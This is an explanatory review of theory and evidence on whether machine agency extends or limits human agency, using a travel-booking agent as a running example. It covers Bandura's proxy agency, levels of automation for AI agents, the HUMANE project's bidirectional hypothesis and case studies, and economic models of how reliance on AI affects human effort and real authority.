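# Whether machine agency limits or extends human agency: theory and evidence on effects in both directions

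## What human, machine and proxy agency mean

Agency is the capacity to act in a setting in line with goals. Philosophers and psychologists traditionally kept the word for people, but computer scientists now also use it for software, and researchers who study people working with machines ask how the two kinds of agency affect each other. Someone who hands a task to a machine may get more done, but may also decide less, feel less in control or lose skill. People can also affect machine agency by overruling machines and leaving much of what machines can do unused. *The Interplay between Human and Machine Agency* (Pickering, Engen and Walland, 2017) discusses both directions together. The claim that each kind of agency changes the other is the bidirectional hypothesis, and whether the evidence supports it depends a good deal on what counts as agency.

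A year earlier, the same three researchers had offered a working definition of agency that covers both humans and machines. Engen, Pickering and Walland (2016), in *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks; Impacts and Trust Implications*, define it as a capacity to carry out activities in an environment in line with a set of goals, which shape how much and in what way the actor takes part. The environment is a human-machine network, a group of people and machines whose interaction produces effects that neither would produce alone. An actor's agency within a network depends on which activities it can perform, how open those activities are, and how far it can interact with others. An online forum moderator has more agency than an ordinary member, and a temperature sensor has very little. Someone who types the distorted words of a reCAPTCHA test belongs to a network of millions but has no influence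 on its other members.

For machines in particular, Engen and colleagues look at four things:

- how far the machine performs activities of a personal and creative kind, such as tailoring a health programme to one patient
- how far it influences other actors in the network
- how far it enables people to act through it
- how far people perceive it as having agency

Under the third item, a machine has more agency the more it lets people act through it. More machine agency then brings more human agency by definition, and to that extent no experiment could show otherwise. The fourth item depends on how an onlooker sees the machine, so a human name and a friendly voice could raise a machine's score without changing its abilities. The term "machine agency" is clearer if it covers only what a machine can do, decide and influence in a system it shares with people, and leaves its effect on those people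 as an open question.

### Acting through others

Albert Bandura, the psychologist who developed social cognitive theory, distinguished three modes of agency. Direct personal agency means acting for oneself, which for Bandura involves intention, forethought, regulating one's own conduct and reflecting on one's own abilities. Proxy agency means getting a result by having someone else act on one's behalf, as a client does through a lawyer. Collective agency means working with others to achieve what none of them could achieve alone. Engen and colleagues extend proxy agency to machines, so that a person can also exercise it through software. The person a proxy acts for is called the principal, a term from law and economics.

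Bandura wrote in 2001 that people often surrender control over things they could manage themselves, because direct control takes long practice and brings responsibility and stress. Using a proxy can free them to develop in other ways, but it can also keep them from building competence, leaving their security dependent on someone else's skill, power and goodwill. Lack of competence and dependence on a particular proxy are separate problems. A principal who stays competent still depends on a proxy who has the only key to the building. Having a dozen interchangeable proxies avoids that dependence, but the principal can still forget how to do the job.

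### Five measures of human agency

Bandura's warning already pulls human agency apart, since the client wins the case and learns no law. The research on machines pulls it further. When Pickering and colleagues explain what human agency indicates in practice, they mention both what a person can actually do in the network and the person's belief in being able to reach their goals. Those two can diverge. At least five different things go by the name of human agency in this field:

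- Reach is what a person can get done, with or without help.
- Authority is a matter of who in fact makes the decision.
- Felt control is the experience of causing an outcome, which psychologists call the sense of agency and measure in experiments of their own.
- Retained skill is what a person can still do when someone takes the machine away.
- Own judgement concerns whether a person's beliefs, values and acts remain accurate and their own.

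AI agents that book travel already exist, and they show how human, machine and proxy agency differ. Booking.com has an agent named Lola that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants, as Dent reported in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026). On 12 November 2026, Travelport, Mastercard and two smaller companies announced a live test in which an agent found a flight, booked it, paid for it and obtained the ticket. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the traveller approved the specific booking and price beforehand, and the payment system would have blocked any transaction that did not match the approval. The companies gave no date for a public launch.

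Suppose a traveller asks such an agent to book a four-day trip to Lisbon on a fixed budget. The agent picks the flights and hotel, asks the traveller for approval once, and pays.

The traveller's reach increases, because they have a complete trip after a few minutes, perhaps with a connection they would never have found. But the gain depends on parties outside the arrangement. United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers (Stoltz, *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, 2026), so a traveller who can act only through an agent cannot buy a United ticket. This is the dependence Bandura described, except that the traveller depends on an airline's policy rather than a lawyer's goodwill.

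The traveller's authority probably goes down, even though they approved everything. A vague request leaves questions that somebody has to settle before booking. Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, an article from a company-sponsored series, gives the example of a trip "within company policy", which leaves open whose policy applies and which restrictions come with it. If the agent settles such questions and reduces several hundred flights to one, approving that flight gives the traveller little choice. The payment check in the November test can confirm that the purchase matched the approval, but it doesn't show how many alternatives the traveller saw.

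People can lose authority without feeling less in control. The traveller may still feel entirely in charge when pressing "approve", but may also feel less in control while keeping every formal right to intervene. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people trying out AI agents, one participant wished for a pause button in case the agent went "off the rails", and another wanted a stop button to limit how long it worked.

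A single trip will hardly affect retained skill. But after five years of such trips, the traveller may no longer recognise a connection that is too short, and may discover this when a flight is cancelled and they have to rebook alone. An agent that showed its comparisons could instead teach the traveller something about fares.

The agent could also strengthen or weaken the traveller's own judgement. It may correct a mistaken belief, such as that the cheapest fare includes a suitcase. It may also suggest a hotel that the traveller would not have chosen if anyone had asked what they cared about. One participant in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* made roughly this complaint, saying that the agent had gone ahead without asking about preferences or constraints.

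The agent extended the traveller's agency by getting the trip booked and limited it by choosing the flight. Two researchers who each recorded only one of these effects could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

### Levels of automation

How much each measure changes depends partly on how much the traveller hands over. Engineers describe this with levels of automation, which specify how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to carrying out a decision. Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) lists precedents for its own risk tiers that include a general model of how people interact with automation and the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use.

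The effect of automation on operators depends partly on how much of the task it takes over. In *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017) summarise earlier research as showing that automation which only collects and analyses information typically improves routine performance and does not make people worse at coping when it fails. Automation that does more than this can leave operators with a poorer grasp of the situation when something unexpected happens.

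*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale of five levels, each named after the role left to the user. Its running example is a research report, but the last column below applies the levels to the trip.

| Level | User's role | What the user still does | The trip to Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The traveller searches, and the agent summarises hotel reviews when asked |
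| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over at any time | The agent books flights while the traveller looks for a hotel |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback; the agent leads | The agent asks what sort of hotel the traveller likes, then finds one |
| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off on consequential actions | The agent selects a hotel and asks for a yes |
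| 5 | Observer | Watches, with an emergency off-switch as the only control | The agent books everything, and the traveller reads the log |

The names can be confusing because different scales use "consultant" differently. On the scale in the table, the consultant is the human, and the agent runs the work. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another current scale on which the consultant is the AI, which contributes only when a person calls on it.

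Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has a low level of autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every step. They also distinguish autonomy, the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user, from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only call a calculator, but runs all day unsupervised, has high autonomy and little agency. Machine agency in the broader sense of what a machine can do, decide and influence includes both.

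Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by letting it attempt a set of tasks alone, then adding human involvement round by round until it passes a chosen threshold. The amount of help it needed gives the level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead assigned levels to 30 widely used products based on public documents and information from developers, as of the end of 2025. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3. Agents that operate a web browser were at levels 4 to 5 and gave the user little chance to step in midway. Business agents ran at levels 3 to 5 once a company had set them up. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet carried on by itself once started. Four of the 30 products ran autonomously but had no documented way to stop them.

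Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so their levels describe how developers arranged control, which may differ from how users exercise it. The difference is likely to be largest at level 4. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", in which a bored user approves whatever appears on the screen. That user formally holds a veto, but the agent decides, so authority as defined above has passed to the machine without any change of level.

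A single number also doesn't show which part of a task a person has handed to the machine. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) varied people's control over planning and execution separately. Some participants could edit the plan an AI assistant drew up and others had to accept it, and in each group only some could intervene while the assistant carried the plan out. A traveller who plans a trip and leaves the booking to an agent would score somewhere in the middle of a five-point scale, and so would one who lets the agent plan and then books by hand.

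Three more terms describe what people do at any level. Delegation is choosing in advance to let the machine decide or act, for example by telling it to "book whatever is cheapest". Reliance is using the machine's output while nominally keeping the decision, as when the traveller reads one recommendation and accepts it. Override is replacing the machine's decision with one's own, or the reverse, as when a payment system refuses a purchase the cardholder wants to make.

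### Whether machines are agents at all

Not everyone accepts that a machine can have agency. Even Engen and colleagues argue that machines have no self-generated intention or motivation, and therefore no true direct personal agency. They add that it is often more useful to speak of the intentions of the people who designed the machines. Pickering and colleagues contrast the "conscious intentionality" of people, who have some freedom in what they do, with the "programmed intentionality" of machines, which affect behaviour by following predetermined rules.

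The machine half of that contrast is out of date. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) point out that today's AI agents rest on models that acquire their abilities from large amounts of data through fairly generic learning algorithms, not from rules that people write down. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, made entirely novel moves, and it played better as its developers removed human input. Chai and Railton prefer to treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representing the environment, pursuing goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing among them, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps the living room has these capacities to a low degree, and an agent that devises its own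 sub-goals has them to a higher degree. They grant that people still set most of the end goals, as a passenger sets the destination of a driverless taxi.

This is a good reply to the objection that machines are programmed. It does not answer the objection that they are not conscious, because having all seven capacities does not imply being aware of anything. Someone who thinks agency requires conscious intention can accept the facts about AlphaZero and still deny that it is an agent.

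Another definition, associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour, ignores the machine's internal workings and counts as an agent anything that makes a difference to what happens. Software that suggests a flight is an agent in the traveller's decision if the traveller takes that flight, but not if the traveller ignores the suggestion, even though the output is the same in both cases. Defining agency as impact suits research on people and machines because the definition depends on what took place between them. It is also very broad, since it counts a coin that the traveller tosses to choose between Lisbon and Porto as an agent.

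Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), reject the intention view and find the impact view inadequate because it neglects power and accountability. They argue that agency arises in social relations, when people treat someone or something as able to shape its own conduct and answerable for it, rather than residing in an individual person or device. They examined six definitions of software agents from the 1990s and found that all six included control over behaviour, but only one included any element of accountability. They chose the six as typical examples, so the finding illustrates a way of thinking but does not measure how common it was. They also suspect a motive behind the current talk of "agentic" AI, since a company may escape blame if the model it sells is treated as the agent.

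Their methodological objection is harder to dismiss. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency is not a measurable quantity and that speaking of "more" or "less" of it is not useful. If she is right, the sentence "machine agency rose and human agency fell" has no clear meaning.

Researchers can study the empirical question without that sentence. They could build a booking agent in two versions, at level 2 and at level 4, give each to a different group of travellers, and record which trips got booked, how often the traveller's own choice prevailed, how much in control people felt, how well they planned a trip unaided a month later, and whether they knew what they had paid for. Such a study would not need to assume that the software has intentions or that agency is a substance that flows from one party to the other. Staufer and colleagues similarly use words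 such as "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, without attributing human-like intentions to the products they list.

The five measures leave out blame, which Timaite and Castelle ask about. If the agent books the wrong week, some person or company has to answer for it, and knowing who picked the dates will not always tell us which one. But whether people who work through machines get more done, decide less or forget how to manage alone does not depend on what we call the machine.

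## The two-way hypothesis and the case studies behind it

The idea that people and machines change each other's agency grew out of research on business software. In 2005 the information systems researchers Jeremy Rose and Matthew Jones described a "double dance of agency" between people and the systems they work with. Engen and colleagues summarise this as human agency both responding to machine agency and shaping it, with outcomes emerging from the interaction. They add that the evidence was narrow, because Rose and Jones had looked only at enterprise resource planning systems, which companies use to run their accounts, stock and orders.

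The double dance was a response to two sociological theories. In Anthony Giddens's structuration theory, only people have agency, whereas Latour's actor-network theory gives machines the same weight as people. Rose, Jones and Truex (2005), in *Socio-Theoretic Accounts of IS*, found neither account of how humans and machines interact particularly convincing. They credited both humans and machines with agency, but kept self-awareness, social awareness and intention for humans.

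In 2011 Paul Leonardi, who studies technology in organisations, argued that people who find a technology constraining change the technology, while people who see new possibilities in it change their own routines. He compared the process to overlapping roof tiles, since each change rests on the earlier ones, and illustrated it with simulation software for designing cars.

Leonardi's claim is testable, which is a point in its favour. It would count against the claim if staff who felt constrained worked around the software instead of having it changed. The claim suits some settings better than others. A carmaker can have its simulation software rewritten, but a traveller who dislikes how a booking agent picks hotels can only adjust its settings, overrule it or stop using it.

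### The 2017 model

Pickering and colleagues included the two-way hypothesis in a larger model of how people behave in human-machine networks. They started from work by Thatcher, McKnight and others on trust in information technology, which had relied on students and IT professionals. They added regulation, perceived risk, and human and machine agency. In the model, people's behaviour depends mainly on self-efficacy, Bandura's term for the belief that they can achieve what they want, here within the network, and on trust in the network. People engage more when either is higher, and they trust the network less when they perceive more risk. Social norms also influence behaviour.

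Fifteen hypotheses connect these factors. Nine of them state whether the connection is positive or negative, but only two of the seven that mention human or machine agency do so.

Pickering and colleagues hypothesized that machine agency falls as regulation increases, because rules limit what machines may do (H1b). They also hypothesized that regulation affects human agency (H1c), but they didn't specify a direction because they expected effects both ways. Suppose a patient with arthritis uses an app that logs their movements and reports to a clinic. A data-protection law makes the app seem less risky, so the patient trusts it more, and another hypothesis (H5a) links more trust with more human agency. But a different rule might forbid the app from suggesting a new dose, which would reduce what the patient can do through it.

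The argument about the dose works only if machine agency raises human agency. If machines mostly constrained people, a rule that limited machines would free people. Regulation would then increase human agency by both routes, and there would be no reason to leave the direction of H1c open. The reasoning behind H1c therefore rests on the assumption that more capable machines help people, which is part of what the model was supposed to test.

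Both routes may also be weaker than they look. Engen and colleagues describe a small pilot in which patients with chronic conditions showed no concern about what happened to their data, because they wanted to share it to help others. A privacy law could hardly have increased these patients' trust by easing such concerns. Pickering and colleagues, who propose H1b, also give a counterexample to it. They count technical standards as regulation and say that standards such as HL7, which lets health systems exchange data, may have a positive effect on both people and machines.

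Pickering and colleagues propose in hypothesis H6a that "Machine agency in an HMN [human-machine network] is directly related to human agency." They give three reasons for expecting effects in both directions. Machines can enhance what people do, through the proxy agency that Bandura described. Citing Leonardi, they add that people may also experience machines as a constraint on their own activity or on a whole process. Finally, people may constrain machines if they "simply do not need the full capabilities of machines".

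Leaving a machine's capabilities unused constrains its agency if agency means actual influence, but not if it means capacity. Someone who uses a spreadsheet only to add up a column limits its influence on the result without changing what it can do. A company that cuts off an AI agent's access to the payment system reduces both its capacity and its influence.

Hypothesis H6b is that machine agency affects computer self-efficacy, a person's belief in what they can do with a computer. Again, the hypothesis doesn't predict a direction. Pickering and colleagues expect that more capable machines may make some groups more confident and others less, depending on how they appraise technology, and that age and cultural background complicate this effect.

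Machine agency could also extend and limit the same person's sense of agency. Research on self-efficacy distinguishes an internal form, the belief that one can do something alone, from an external form, the belief that one can do it with suitable support. A better booking agent might raise a traveller's external self-efficacy and lower the internal kind. The external form is roughly a belief about what the traveller can get done, and the internal form about the skill they retain. A questionnaire score that averaged the two could show no change.

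### Four ways to satisfy H6a

"Directly related" could mean that two things rise and fall together, or that they are connected with nothing in between. Pickering and colleagues call H6a a generic hypothesis and write that the nature of the relationship may need more careful consideration.

Two of the three, Walland and Pickering (2017), soon published a follow-up, *Mediated behavioural change in human-machine networks*, which contains both positive and negative versions of the link. They say that machine agency allows people to achieve more and so raises their self-efficacy. They also argue that a more structured workflow increases machine agency while constraining people. Loosening the workflow gives people flexibility, but the machine may then have to do more, not less, to support the wider range of things they want to do.

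If each kind of agency can go up or down, there are four combinations, and all four are easy to find.

| Machine agency | Human agency | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Staff may take on a wider range of tasks, and the software does more to support them |
| Up | Down | The software fixes the order of every step, and staff follow it |
| Down | Up | A traveller takes away an agent's permission to choose flights and picks from the full list |
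| Down | Down | An airline bans booking agents, and a traveller who can book only through an agent loses access to its flights |

H6a is compatible with every row. Only a finding of no relationship would count against it, and even that would be weak evidence. If more capable machines helped half the respondents and hindered the other half equally, the overall correlation would be about zero even though the machines affected everyone.

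The examples also use different measures of human agency. In the first and last rows, the main change is in reach, which moves in the same direction as machine agency. In the middle rows, the change is in authority, which moves in the opposite direction. Authority over any single decision is close to a fixed sum, because if the software picks the flight, the traveller doesn't. Reach has no such limit, since a person and a machine can both do more than before. Human authority can grow overall only if the machine's work creates new decisions for people to make, or frees them to make decisions that nobody had time for.

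A falsifiable hypothesis would name the measure and the direction of the effect. For example, it might predict that letting an agent select flights increases travellers' reach but reduces their retained skill. Either half could be false while the other was true.

### The planned survey

Pickering and colleagues planned to test their model, first with a focus group of six to ten people familiar with trust as a concept, whose comments they would use to refine it. They would then run a public survey, hosted by the University of Southampton, for about four weeks, aiming for about 200 valid responses. They wanted to avoid the common dependence on undergraduates, and if too few people replied, they would recruit more through the existing respondents.

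They would then have analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, in which researchers specify in advance which factors influence which and check how well that pattern fits the correlations in the data.

Such a survey could have shown whether people who trust a network also feel more capable in it, but it was less suited to testing whether the influence runs both ways. Walland and Pickering describe the model's link as running from machine agency to human agency, and a good fit for that model does not rule out an effect in the opposite direction. To separate the two, researchers need to follow people over time or change one side themselves, for example by comparing two versions of a booking agent. A questionnaire would also presumably have recorded how capable respondents thought the machine was, which can change with the machine's reputation even if its abilities stay the same.

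The paper promised results "in the coming months", but they seem never to have appeared. The research was part of HUMANE, an EU-funded project on human-machine networks. Three publication lists include no test of the model: CORDIS's *HUMANE*, the European Commission's list of the project's reports and publications; dblp's *John Brian Pickering*, which runs to January 2025; and the University of Southampton's staff page *Dr Brian Pickering*, which runs to 2022. HUMANE did run an online survey, but CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* describes it as a way to consult people involved in the sharing economy, eHealth and citizen participation about future plans.

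The same report describes a simulation that comes closer to a quantitative study of machine agency. HUMANE researchers modelled edit wars on Wikipedia, in which two editors or bots keep undoing each other's changes, and explored whether giving bots more agency might help. The simulation predicted the emergence of edit wars with an average accuracy of 91.5%. That is a good result for such a model, but it does not show whether more capable bots let human editors do more or leave them less to decide.

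Tams, Thatcher and Craig (2018), in *How and why trust matters in post-adoptive usage*, studied how internal and external self-efficacy connect trust in a technology with its continued use. This covers another part of the model and does not address H6a. In a later theoretical paper, Gibbs, Kirkwood and colleagues extended structuration theory to include machine agency and described humans and machines as engaged in a "dialectic of control". They stated that they were not offering testable hypotheses.

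### Three case studies

Without the survey, the main empirical support for the two-way hypothesis is the work of Følstad and colleagues, which Pickering and colleagues cite as indicating a "bi-directional and synergistic relationship". Engen and Pickering belong to both groups. Følstad and colleagues had noticed that earlier research, including most of the experiments in a meta-analysis by Onnasch and others, was about whether automation helps people reach existing goals more efficiently. They wanted to know whether automation could also lead people to change their goals and ways of working.

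The case studies covered three systems that support human decisions, in air traffic management, public crisis management and crowd evacuation. Of the 24 participants across the three studies, 18 were developers or other project staff and only six were end users. The researchers transcribed the interviews and group discussions, identified recurring themes and checked the findings with participants. Checking with participants can catch misquotations but can't show whether their expectations were correct.

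Følstad and colleagues also organised the interviews and the analysis around HUMANE's scheme for classifying networks, which draws on the double dance of agency. Participants therefore described their work within a framework that already treated human and machine agency as intertwined, which is a reasonable way to explore how the two might be connected but a poor way to test whether they are.

#### Air traffic management

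The first case was a research project developing automated support for managing arrivals and departures at airports. Følstad and colleagues interviewed four project representatives and then held a workshop with them. The representatives described both human and machine agency as low in current operations. Operators mostly follow procedures and rules of thumb because the work is complex and mistakes are dangerous. Their scheduling and monitoring tools give little intelligent advice.

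The interviewees saw a problem in operators handling traffic one after another, because a choice that looks good early on may force a worse one on a later operator. Each operator tries to keep traffic moving smoothly at one airport, which is not always best for the whole network. The researchers hoped that software could take over small local decisions and negotiate detailed schedules between locations. One of them described the aim as gradual automation "so that the human can focus on larger, more critical, tactical, or strategical decisions".

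Operators under this plan would lose authority over some details and gain it over larger decisions. Whether they gained authority overall would depend on how often those decisions came up and whether managers let operators make them. The project also aimed to preserve operators' competence and their grasp of the situation, and the researchers thought it would help if the software acted as a kind of team member. But operators who no longer sequence aircraft get less practice at it. The project was still under way, and Følstad and colleagues did not measure any change in performance or skill. The four people who predicted these benefits were working on building the system and did not direct the traffic themselves.

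#### Public crisis management

The second case has the strongest evidence because it includes interviews with people who used the system. It concerns software that helps public bodies share information and coordinate their response in a crisis. Følstad and colleagues interviewed six development representatives and six end users, and held a workshop with the developers.

Here the participants rated human agency as high and machine agency as low. People made nearly all the decisions, and almost everything the system did automatically resulted from how they had set it up. But the users said that many crisis managers, though experts in their own field, lacked the technical knowledge to configure the software for their organisation. As a result, their wide authority over the system did not let them do much with it.

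They wanted more automation for that reason. The software could, for example, find the action plans and checklists relevant to an incident, and gather and organise information as the crisis developed. One user asked for "smart systems that can do some of the thinking for us", but insisted on room to improvise and the ability to stop the system.

This case comes closest to supporting both directions of the hypothesis. People had to configure the machine, so their limited technical knowledge limited what it could do. Because the machine did not act on its own, they were left with a task they could not do well. This part of the evidence is more solid than a forecast because users were reporting a difficulty they already had. The effect of their preferred solution, an automatic search for action plans, was still a forecast. The search might save crucial minutes, or it might retrieve the wrong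 plan and lead a hurried team to follow it.

#### Crowd evacuation

The third system used live sensor data to help staff evacuate places such as airports and sports stadiums. Følstad and colleagues held two focus groups with a total of eight project representatives. These groups probably overlap with sessions that HUMANE ran in autumn 2016. *HUMANE external case study* describes that work as a validation of the project's own classification scheme and method, and the transcript *HUMANE focus group* (2016) lists five participants as "research engineers". If these were the same sessions, their main purpose was to judge HUMANE's method, not to find out what the evacuation system did for its users.

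According to the participants, human and machine agency are both low when staff monitor a venue on an ordinary day. The machine looks for possible problems, and staff only check them. Both kinds of agency increase in an emergency, when the system processes more data in real time and staff make more decisions. This does not show that either increase causes the other, since the emergency raises both.

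The result also depends on whose agency is considered. During an evacuation, staff try to control what evacuees do for safety, so they gain authority partly at the crowd's expense. The participants suggested that smart signs could immediately show new escape routes and the reasons for them, such as a blocked corridor. An evacuee who knows why a sign points left can better decide whether to follow it. The participants also thought that evacuees might become active members of the network, and that the system could detect a route the crowd had started to take by itself and help staff guide people along it.

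Participants in all three cases were largely talking about what a system might do once it was better, and later work by Pickering gives a reason to be careful with such answers. In *Tell me what that means to you*, Pickering, Phillips and Surridge (2022) analysed how employees of small and medium-sized companies talked about new cybersecurity tools. They found that potential users often looked past a tool's current faults and imagined how a future version would help them in their jobs. All the participants were working with the developers on joint projects, which the researchers acknowledge gave them an incentive to respond positively. People describing a system they are building themselves have an even stronger incentive to do so.

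The evacuation group expected drawbacks as well as benefits. They mentioned that operators worried about their jobs, and that a venue's owner could use better decision support either to make the venue safer with the same number of staff or to maintain the existing level of safety with fewer. One participant imagined an owner who wanted to cut costs by having each member of staff monitor five times as many cameras. Someone in that job could watch far more of the stadium, but would have a fifth of the time for each screen and would still be accountable for decisions based on the system's reports.

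## Formal models of machine help, human effort and control

Hypothesis H6a left open which kind of human agency it covers, but anyone who builds a mathematical model has to specify this. Economists have modelled how hard people work when a machine might find the answer for them, and who really makes the decision in that case. Computer scientists have modelled how much a person's actions can change what happens next, and have built assistants designed to increase that influence.

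### Formal and real authority

The economic models start from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In this report, authority, one of the five measures of human agency, means real authority.

People can keep formal authority, the right to decide, while losing real authority, effective control over the decision. Suppose a boss must choose among several projects without knowing what any of them would bring. At least one would be a disaster, so choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. If an employee has investigated and recommends a project, the boss does best to approve it, even though the employee has probably recommended a personal favourite. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. It is a reasonable choice, unlike the approvals given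 out of boredom that worry Feng and colleagues. A traveller is in the same position when a booking agent recommends a flight and the traveller knows nothing about the ones it rejected.

The boss can also investigate, but the more likely the boss is to find out what the projects are worth, the less effort the employee makes. Let E be the probability that the boss finds out, and e the probability that the employee does. A boss who finds out picks the boss's own favourite, so the employee's work matters only when the boss doesn't find out, which has probability 1 − E. If getting their own favourite is worth b to the employee, they raise e until the marginal cost of doing so equals (1 − E)b, which falls as E rises.

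Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, such as tax inspection, where everyone knows in advance what counts as cheating and more checking improves behaviour. In their model, nobody knows the right answer at the start, and a well-informed boss gives the employee less reason to search for it. The boss can restore some of the effort by giving the employee the right to decide, but then sometimes gets a worse project.

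### When a machine does the investigating

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the boss's investigation with a machine's. The principal in their model is an organisation that has both an employee and an AI system. Events run in this order:

1. The organisation gives the right to decide to the employee or to the AI.
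2. The employee chooses how much effort to put into finding out what the projects are worth.
3. Whichever of the two lacks the right to decide reports what it has found, in a form the other can verify.
4. The one with the right to decide picks a project, or none.

At the start no one knows which project is which, but everyone knows how good the AI is. The AI identifies the projects with probability E, and using it costs nothing extra. The employee identifies them with probability e, which takes effort. The AI picks the project that is best for the organisation, worth B. The employee's favourite is worth αB to the organisation, where α is at most 1. Athey and colleagues give the example of a lorry driver who wants to drive through a friend's town, but who may also handle unusual roadworks better than the software.

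If the AI has the right to decide, the organisation can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB, and the employee works until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − E)b. If the employee has the right to decide, the organisation can expect eαB + (1 − e)EB, and the employee works until that cost equals (1 − βE)b, where βb is what they get from the organisation's favourite project. Since β is at most 1, employees work at least as hard when they have the right to decide as when the AI has it. In both cases a better AI reduces their effort, a danger Athey and colleagues describe as people falling "asleep at the wheel".

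A better machine therefore finds more answers while the employee finds fewer, and the organisation can be worse off overall. Athey and colleagues work through a case in which effort costs e²/2 and b is 1. With the AI in charge, the employee chooses e = 1 − E. The table shows the results for α = 0.8.

| Chance that the AI finds the answer | Chance that the employee does | Organisation's expected payoff, as a share of B |
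|---|---|---|
| 0 (no machine) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

In general, the payoff falls as the machine improves until E reaches 1 − 1/(2α), and the organisation is better off without the machine until E reaches 2 − 1/α. Giving the employee the final decision doesn't make a mediocre machine worth having in this example, because the organisation would then gain from it only if E exceeded α.

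This example favours having no machine, because it assumes that the unaided employee always finds the answer. If b were 0.5, the employee would find it half the time without help, and every improvement in the AI would benefit the organisation. The general result is that an organisation can do better with a less reliable machine when its employees are capable, have roughly the same goals as the organisation and cut their effort sharply as the machine improves. An experiment with recruiters has since tested the prediction about effort.

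The model also covers the other half of the bidirectional hypothesis. An organisation near the top of the table may do best to weaken the machine deliberately, even if people have the skill to use it and nobody overrules it. Athey and colleagues call such a system "unreliable AI". They distinguish it from "replacement AI", which makes the decision itself and which the organisation wants to be as good as possible, and from "augmentation AI", whose improvements help a person who still makes the decision.

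Their fourth type, "antagonistic AI", sometimes recommends projects that the employee particularly dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid depending on it. This is worthwhile only if the bad recommendations hurt the employee much more than the organisation. The model also assumes that the employee never quits, which is doubtful when the employer has deliberately chosen such software.

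### When checking stops being worthwhile

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how sudden the loss can be. A machine is right with probability p, and an uncaught error does 50 units of harm. Checking the machine's output takes a person effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm and catches 80% of errors. Checking therefore prevents an average of 0.8 × 50 × (1 − p), or 40(1 − p), units of harm. This exceeds the effort as long as p is below 0.975, so a person who bears all the harm checks below that point and stops above it.

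Most checkers don't bear the whole loss. A checker who bears a fifth of it loses 10 when an error gets through, so a check saves them only 8(1 − p), and they stop checking once p reaches 0.875. Between 0.875 and 0.975, checking is worthwhile overall but not for the checker.

| Machine is right | Checker who bears a fifth of the loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 87% of the time | Checks | 1 + 0.13 × 0.2 × 50 = 2.3 |
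| 90% of the time | Does not check | 0.10 × 50 = 5.0 |
| 95.4% of the time | Does not check | 0.046 × 50 = 2.3 |

Raising the machine's accuracy by three percentage points, to 90%, more than doubles the total cost, which doesn't return to its earlier level until accuracy reaches about 95.4%. If the checker had kept checking at 90% accuracy, the total would have fallen to 2.0. The employer could restore checking at that accuracy by making the checker bear more than a quarter of the loss, or by reducing the checker's cost per check to below 0.8.

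At 90% the checker still has formal authority, but real authority has passed to the machine.

The checker in this example knows p exactly and always catches the same share of errors, but real checkers may not. Like the people in the two economic models, the checker also cares only about results and effort. Someone who likes making decisions would keep checking even when the gain no longer justified the effort, and experiments on delegation measure this preference as a "control premium". Aghion and Tirole describe something similar when they observe that employers usually leave clothes and hairstyles to the employee, but in their model the employee wants that authority only to get the preferred result, and would be just as happy if the employer made the same choice.

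Athey and colleagues' model also leaves out change over time, because the employee decides how hard to work only once. It therefore does not cover whether the employee retains skill, even though its central quantity, e, is what a person can find out without the machine. If investigating keeps a skill in practice, an employee who slackens this year will find fewer answers next year, and the organisation will have more reason to rely on the machine. But the machine's reports could also teach the employee what a good project looks like.

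### Empowerment as a measure of agency

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that does not require knowing what a person wants. They called it empowerment, and defined it as the largest possible flow of information from an agent's actions to later states of the world:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, or series of actions, and S′ is the later state. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, which is how much learning the action would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among actions, so the result reflects what the person could influence, whatever they actually do.

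If each choice reliably leads to its own outcome, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. A traveller who can get any of four flights has 2 bits. If a booking agent finds four more, the traveller can get any of eight and has 3 bits. If the agent books the same flight whatever the traveller asks for, the traveller has 0 bits, because an observer can learn nothing about the outcome from the request.

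A single scale now measures both help and hindrance. It combines reach with authority by counting the results a proxy obtains only as far as they depend on what the principal asks for. The traveller with 0 bits may therefore be on exactly the flight they would have picked.

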